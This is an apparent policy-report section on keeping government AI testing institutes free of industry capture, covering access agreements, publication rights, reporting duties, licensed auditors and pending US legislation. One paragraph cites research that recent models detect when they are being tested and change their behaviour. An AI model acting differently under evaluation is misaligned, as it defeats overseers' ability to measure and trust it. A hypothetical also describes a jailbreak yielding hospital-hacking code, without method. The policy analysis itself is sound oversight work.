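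In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, labelled 100 news articles with it and counted 249 instances. Of the articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The researchers had collected their articles because they dealt with capture, so the Reuters figure is a better guide to how often the press reports lobbying, though neither figure measures how often lobbying happens.

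The total of 249 also depends heavily on judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list includes companies ignoring existing laws, which requires no influence over an official, so many instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

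The result on agenda-setting matters most for an institute. A lab that helps decide which dangers count and how to measure them can influence the findings without asking anyone to change them.

### Access by agreement or by law

Britain and the United States test models by agreement with labs, while the EU can demand access by law. Anthropic showed the weakness of such agreements when it released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute.

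In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

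Access required by law takes more staff and lawyers than access by agreement, and it may yield less information, because a lab under a legal duty will tend to hand over only what the statute lists. Under their agreements with the British institute, labs provide models with the safeguards turned off and details of unreleased tools, though no British law requires them to. A government could require a minimum by law, such as access to the final model a fixed number of weeks before release, and leave joint research to agreements.

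Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that even access to their weights and training records does not solve this. Full access also meets only the first of the three conditions in a definition of accountability that Rost borrows: others can observe what a body does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences.

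### The right to publish

An agreement between an institute and a lab can give the lab a veto over publication, let it check drafts for trade secrets, or let the institute decide what to publish. The British institute's December report on OpenAI's models shows that it can publish alarming results, at least when the lab agrees with them. In the United States the White House stopped the reports, so an institute's right to publish needs protection from political leaders as well as labs, and only a statute can provide it.

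Illinois has gone further than Senator Budd's request to the White House, though only for private audits. Its 2026 law includes rules on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The main risk of publishing test results is that details of a weakness help attackers. An institute can reduce this risk by publishing how serious the weakness is and whether the lab has fixed it, but not the method for exploiting it. Labs can fairly object that a mistaken finding could lose them customers. Giving them ten working days before publication to correct errors and mark trade secrets would address much of this concern, especially if the institute published the lab's reply. The institute could also list every model it tests, including those whose results it withholds, so that outsiders know those results exist.

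### Passing on suspected breaches

The Bank of England's chief dealer decided for himself whether to report his worries about the currency fix, and he never reported them. An institute could let each tester decide whether to report concerns, or require testers to report them to a senior colleague, a regulator or both.

A duty to report only breaches of the law would miss much of what testers find. Matching orders before the fix was not in itself an offence, and in most countries neither is releasing a model with a dangerous weakness. The duty should therefore also cover serious dangers, with a written threshold. Without one, testers will either report everything or continue to rely on their own judgement. Reports should go to someone who can act on them. In Britain, which has no AI regulator, that could be the National Cyber Security Centre for hacking risks and a named minister for the rest.

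Lawmakers have mostly put the duty on labs instead. A draft US law, the Great American AI Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the director of the US centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would help when a lab notices a problem and admits it, but it would not settle what a government tester should do when the tester sees a problem and the lab disagrees.

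### Testers and enforcers in one body or two

The Tony Blair Institute wants AI safety institutes kept separate from regulators, and the Ada Lovelace Institute now favours a dedicated regulator, while the EU's AI Office combines both roles.

Two bodies can each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. In the currency case, the regulator had a seat on the Bank's main committee and still did not hear what the Bank's chief dealer knew. Separation therefore works only with a duty to report. Separation also spreads scarce specialists across two employers, which is a drawback when the AI Office has only about 40 people working on safety.

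Combining the two saves staff, but it can hide dissent. FDA statisticians' objections to aducanumab reached the agency's outside advisers only because the statisticians' managers insisted on a separate review. A combined body could protect its testers by letting them report directly to the director and publish dissenting assessments.

### Records of contact

The gaps in the FDA's records of its contacts with Biogen show why it matters to keep notes of meetings. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contacts between government and industry. The EU's Taskforce promises a register of meetings and short summaries, which is more than the British institute publishes about its contacts with labs.

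The institute should write its own notes, even when the lab also takes them. It could publish a log with the date, attendees and subject of each meeting, and keep the content confidential for a fixed period. Logging would take little time. The House committees' breakdown listed 118 contacts with Biogen in a year, which would have taken less than ten hours to log at five minutes each.

A log of meetings would let an auditor compare the number of meetings with the number of notes. But it would not reveal what anyone said, and people who want to avoid it can meet at a conference. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected disclosure of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly.

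### Staff, shares and lab money

Rotating testers among labs would spread out the lenient ones, as it does with bank examiners, without making testers tougher on average. Few people understand a particular lab's systems, so a small institute might rotate team leaders and keep its specialists at the same lab.

Wei and colleagues recommend stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, but warn against depriving governments of the expertise they need. The British institute's staff already give up far higher pay, and a two-year ban on joining a lab could deter many of them. A milder rule would require testers to declare job talks with a lab immediately and stop working on that lab's models. It could also cover new staff who come from a lab, as Collin Burns did at the US centre.

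Share ownership is easier to deal with. In Birhane and colleagues' articles, four of the ten revolving-door cases involved officials who still held a stake in a company while in office. The institute can require staff to sell shares in any lab it tests, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic. Selling can be expensive for staff, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly, so the institute may have to accept recusal in the meantime.

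Labs can provide support as cash, computing time or free use of a model. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with credits that OpenAI paid for. The inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. That is 4% of the $10 million a year that Congress gives the US centre, so a public body could pay for such an inquiry, but it would take a noticeable share of the budget.

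Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, which the British institute already receives from taxpayers. Refusing free access to models would make little sense, since testing them is the purpose of the agreement. But the institute could publish the value of that access and refuse money for salaries or for research that the lab helps to choose.

### A third party at the table

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a public interest group should sit with the company and the regulator. They started from a game in which the company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. In a single round, the company does better by evading and the regulator does better by enforcing strictly. If both do so, the result is evasion and lawsuits, which is worse for both than compliance and flexibility. When they deal with each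 other repeatedly, the regulator can stay flexible until the company evades, then punish it, and become flexible again once it complies.

But repeated contact and discretion also give the company the chance and a reason to win the official over. It will then be hard to tell a regulator that has stopped punishing from one that is cooperating sensibly.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator sees, to take part when the regulator and the company negotiate, and to bring a case under the same law. The group can then act when the regulator fails to. They accepted that an overzealous group could destroy useful cooperation.

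Ayres and Braithwaite also expected companies to try to capture the group. A company can offer the group's leaders money, access or status, and after years in their seat, the leaders may value it more than their members' interests. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had grown too comfortable.

Contestability would be harder to achieve in AI because few independent groups have the technical knowledge to compete for a seat. Industry influence over academics came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and some experts thought think tanks faced similar pressures. An institute would need to ask candidates who funds them, and might have to pay their costs from public money.

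Full access to information is also dangerous when it includes working attack methods. The institute could give the full findings to a few security-cleared representatives and summaries to the wider group. The EU's Scientific Panel comes closest to this, though its members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent outside groups. The Belgian survey experiment suggests that the public would also accept a mixed committee more readily than one made up of companies.

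### Terms for leaving

Labs can leave their agreements with the British institute as freely as advertisers left the Do Not Track talks, and Britain has no law like the EU's AI Act to bind them once they do.

An institute without legal powers could still ask a lab for 90 days' notice and a written reason before it leaves the agreement. The institute could also reserve the right to announce that a lab had released a major model without testing, and to publish findings it had made before the lab left. Labs may refuse to sign an agreement that makes leaving embarrassing. The announcement would also be unfair if a foreign government had ordered the lab to hold the model back from testing, so it should mention any such order the institute knows about. The University of Surrey researchers' proposal for guarantees between governments addresses that problem more directly.

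### Licensed auditors

Several American lawmakers want government-licensed private auditors, usually called independent verification organisations, to do some of this work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argues that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Under the model it describes, auditors would test the products directly, and the US centre would decide what level of risk is acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts.

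The laws and bills so far differ in how much they require. The table draws on the Transparency Coalition's account, Cybersecurity Dive, LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
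| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual independent audits of developers of the most advanced models |
| California SB 813 | Law, signed 9 September | State agency designates verification organisations by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law, signed 9 September | Auditor registry by January 2029; unregistered auditors barred |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A state commission recommends how to license auditors |
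| California Assure Act | Proposed | Outside safety auditors inside major AI companies |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress, published in June | Developers with revenue above $500 million must retain a licensed auditor |

The federal draft is narrower than Fathom's idea. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the audits would check whether companies comply with the transparency requirements, so a lab could pass by publishing a weak safety plan and following it. Transformer notes that companies would not have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

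The draft would also shield auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. A shield might persuade firms to take on the new and risky work of auditing AI, but it would weaken the fear of collapse that is supposed to keep auditors honest. If the draft also lets labs choose their own auditors, it would share that weakness with the White House accord.

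The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws because they would set up a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. California will also convene stakeholder working groups to write the standards for its auditors, so it too will have to decide who gets a seat.

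### Writing the US centre into law

The Great American AI Act would also write the US centre into law and put its director in charge of licensing the auditors. Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Licensing would make the centre a regulator of auditors, even if not of labs. It could then be checking an auditor's work on a model that it had itself tested under a voluntary agreement.

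The draft AI framework would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Transformer thought this had all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. A smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the federal AI security centre a legal basis, let its funding rise to $20 million and order a study of whether to move the centre. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

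A statute would make it harder for a White House to dissolve the centre or leave it without work, but it would protect the centre's findings only if it also included a right to publish and limits on removing the director.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Senate's separate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus in November to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Democrats take over the majority in January,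 and the industry-friendly coalition Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### A serious weakness a week before release

Suppose that seven days before a lab plans to release a model, a government tester finds a short series of prompts that makes the model write working code for breaking into a common hospital records system. The lab needs four weeks to fix the weakness properly, so if it releases on time, the public will be using the faulty model for three weeks. If there is a 10% chance in each of those weeks that an attacker finds the same weakness, the chance over all three weeks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

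Under a purely voluntary agreement, the tester tells the lab that day. The lab blocks the exact prompts by the fifth day, but on the sixth the tester finds that a reworded version still works. The lab can postpone the release or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the institute can warn ministers privately, but hospitals get no warning, and the lab's system card can truthfully state that the institute tested the model.

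Under an agreement with publication rights, the lab knows in advance that the institute will announce any serious weakness left in the model at release, without describing the method. Hospitals can wait before using the model, which gives the lab a commercial reason to postpone the release. But attackers also learn that a weakness exists. If this doubles their weekly chance of finding it to 20%, the risk over three weeks rises from 27% to 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. For the policy to reduce the overall risk, a lab that would otherwise always release on time must therefore postpone in at least 45% of such cases.

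If the tester has a legal duty to report, it must also inform a regulator within a day. The regulator has six days to read the evidence, hear the lab and decide whether to order a delay.

| Arrangement | Who knows before release | Who decides on release | Risk if the model goes out on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Lab, institute, perhaps ministers | Lab | 27% |
| Publication rights | The same, with the public told on release day | Lab | 49% |
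| Legal duty to report | Lab, institute and regulator | Regulator, if it has the power and acts in time | 27% |

The duty to report is of little use if the regulator cannot act within a week. The EU's AI Office took 22 days to send its first formal requests, and its powers may not cover unreleased models. The US government acted against Anthropic's models within days, but it had to improvise with export controls. A better power would let a regulator hold a release for a few weeks if it published its reasons, and the hold would expire automatically. If the tester turned out to be wrong, the lab and its customers would lose weeks rather than months.

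### Would strict terms drive the labs away?

The strongest argument against these rules is that labs can respond by showing the institute less. They already refused to hand over model weights in 2023. If every finding could reach the public or a regulator, a lab's lawyers might vet each answer, and its engineers might stop mentioning unsolved problems. Even excellent rules would protect nobody if the institute had little to examine. The Bank of England's experience supports this worry, because after the scandal the Bank no longer heard who was trading around the fix.

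Other evidence suggests the opposite. The British institute published its results on Mythos within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and the labs kept supplying models. When Anthropic later bypassed the institute, their agreement had no strict terms to escape, and the pressure seems to have come from Washington. Bank examiners, whose access is required by law, often get banks to correct their accounts. OpenAI has publicly asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, although Wei and colleagues found that many companies support regulation more in public than in private.

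No institute has yet tightened its terms with a lab and measured the results. The EU comes closest. Company meetings there seem to have paused since the AI Office gained the power to fine, but it is too early to know whether the two are connected.

The detection-and-action model can be used to estimate how much information an official body could lose before stricter rules left it worse off. In the first section's example, a regulator inside the group detected 60% of breaches and acted on 20% of those, so it dealt with 12% overall. If stricter rules raised its rate of action to 80%, it would deal with more breaches than before as long as it detected more than 15%. The labs would have to hide three quarters of what it used to find to cancel the gain. But if the regulator already acted on 60% of what it found, the break-even detection rate would be 45%, and losing a quarter of its information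 would cancel the gain.

The British institute is probably nearer to the latter position for weaknesses that labs can fix quickly, because labs usually fix them. Publicly reporting every such weakness would risk losing a great deal of information for little benefit. The stricter terms should therefore apply when private persuasion has failed, such as when a lab intends to release a model with a serious weakness unfixed.
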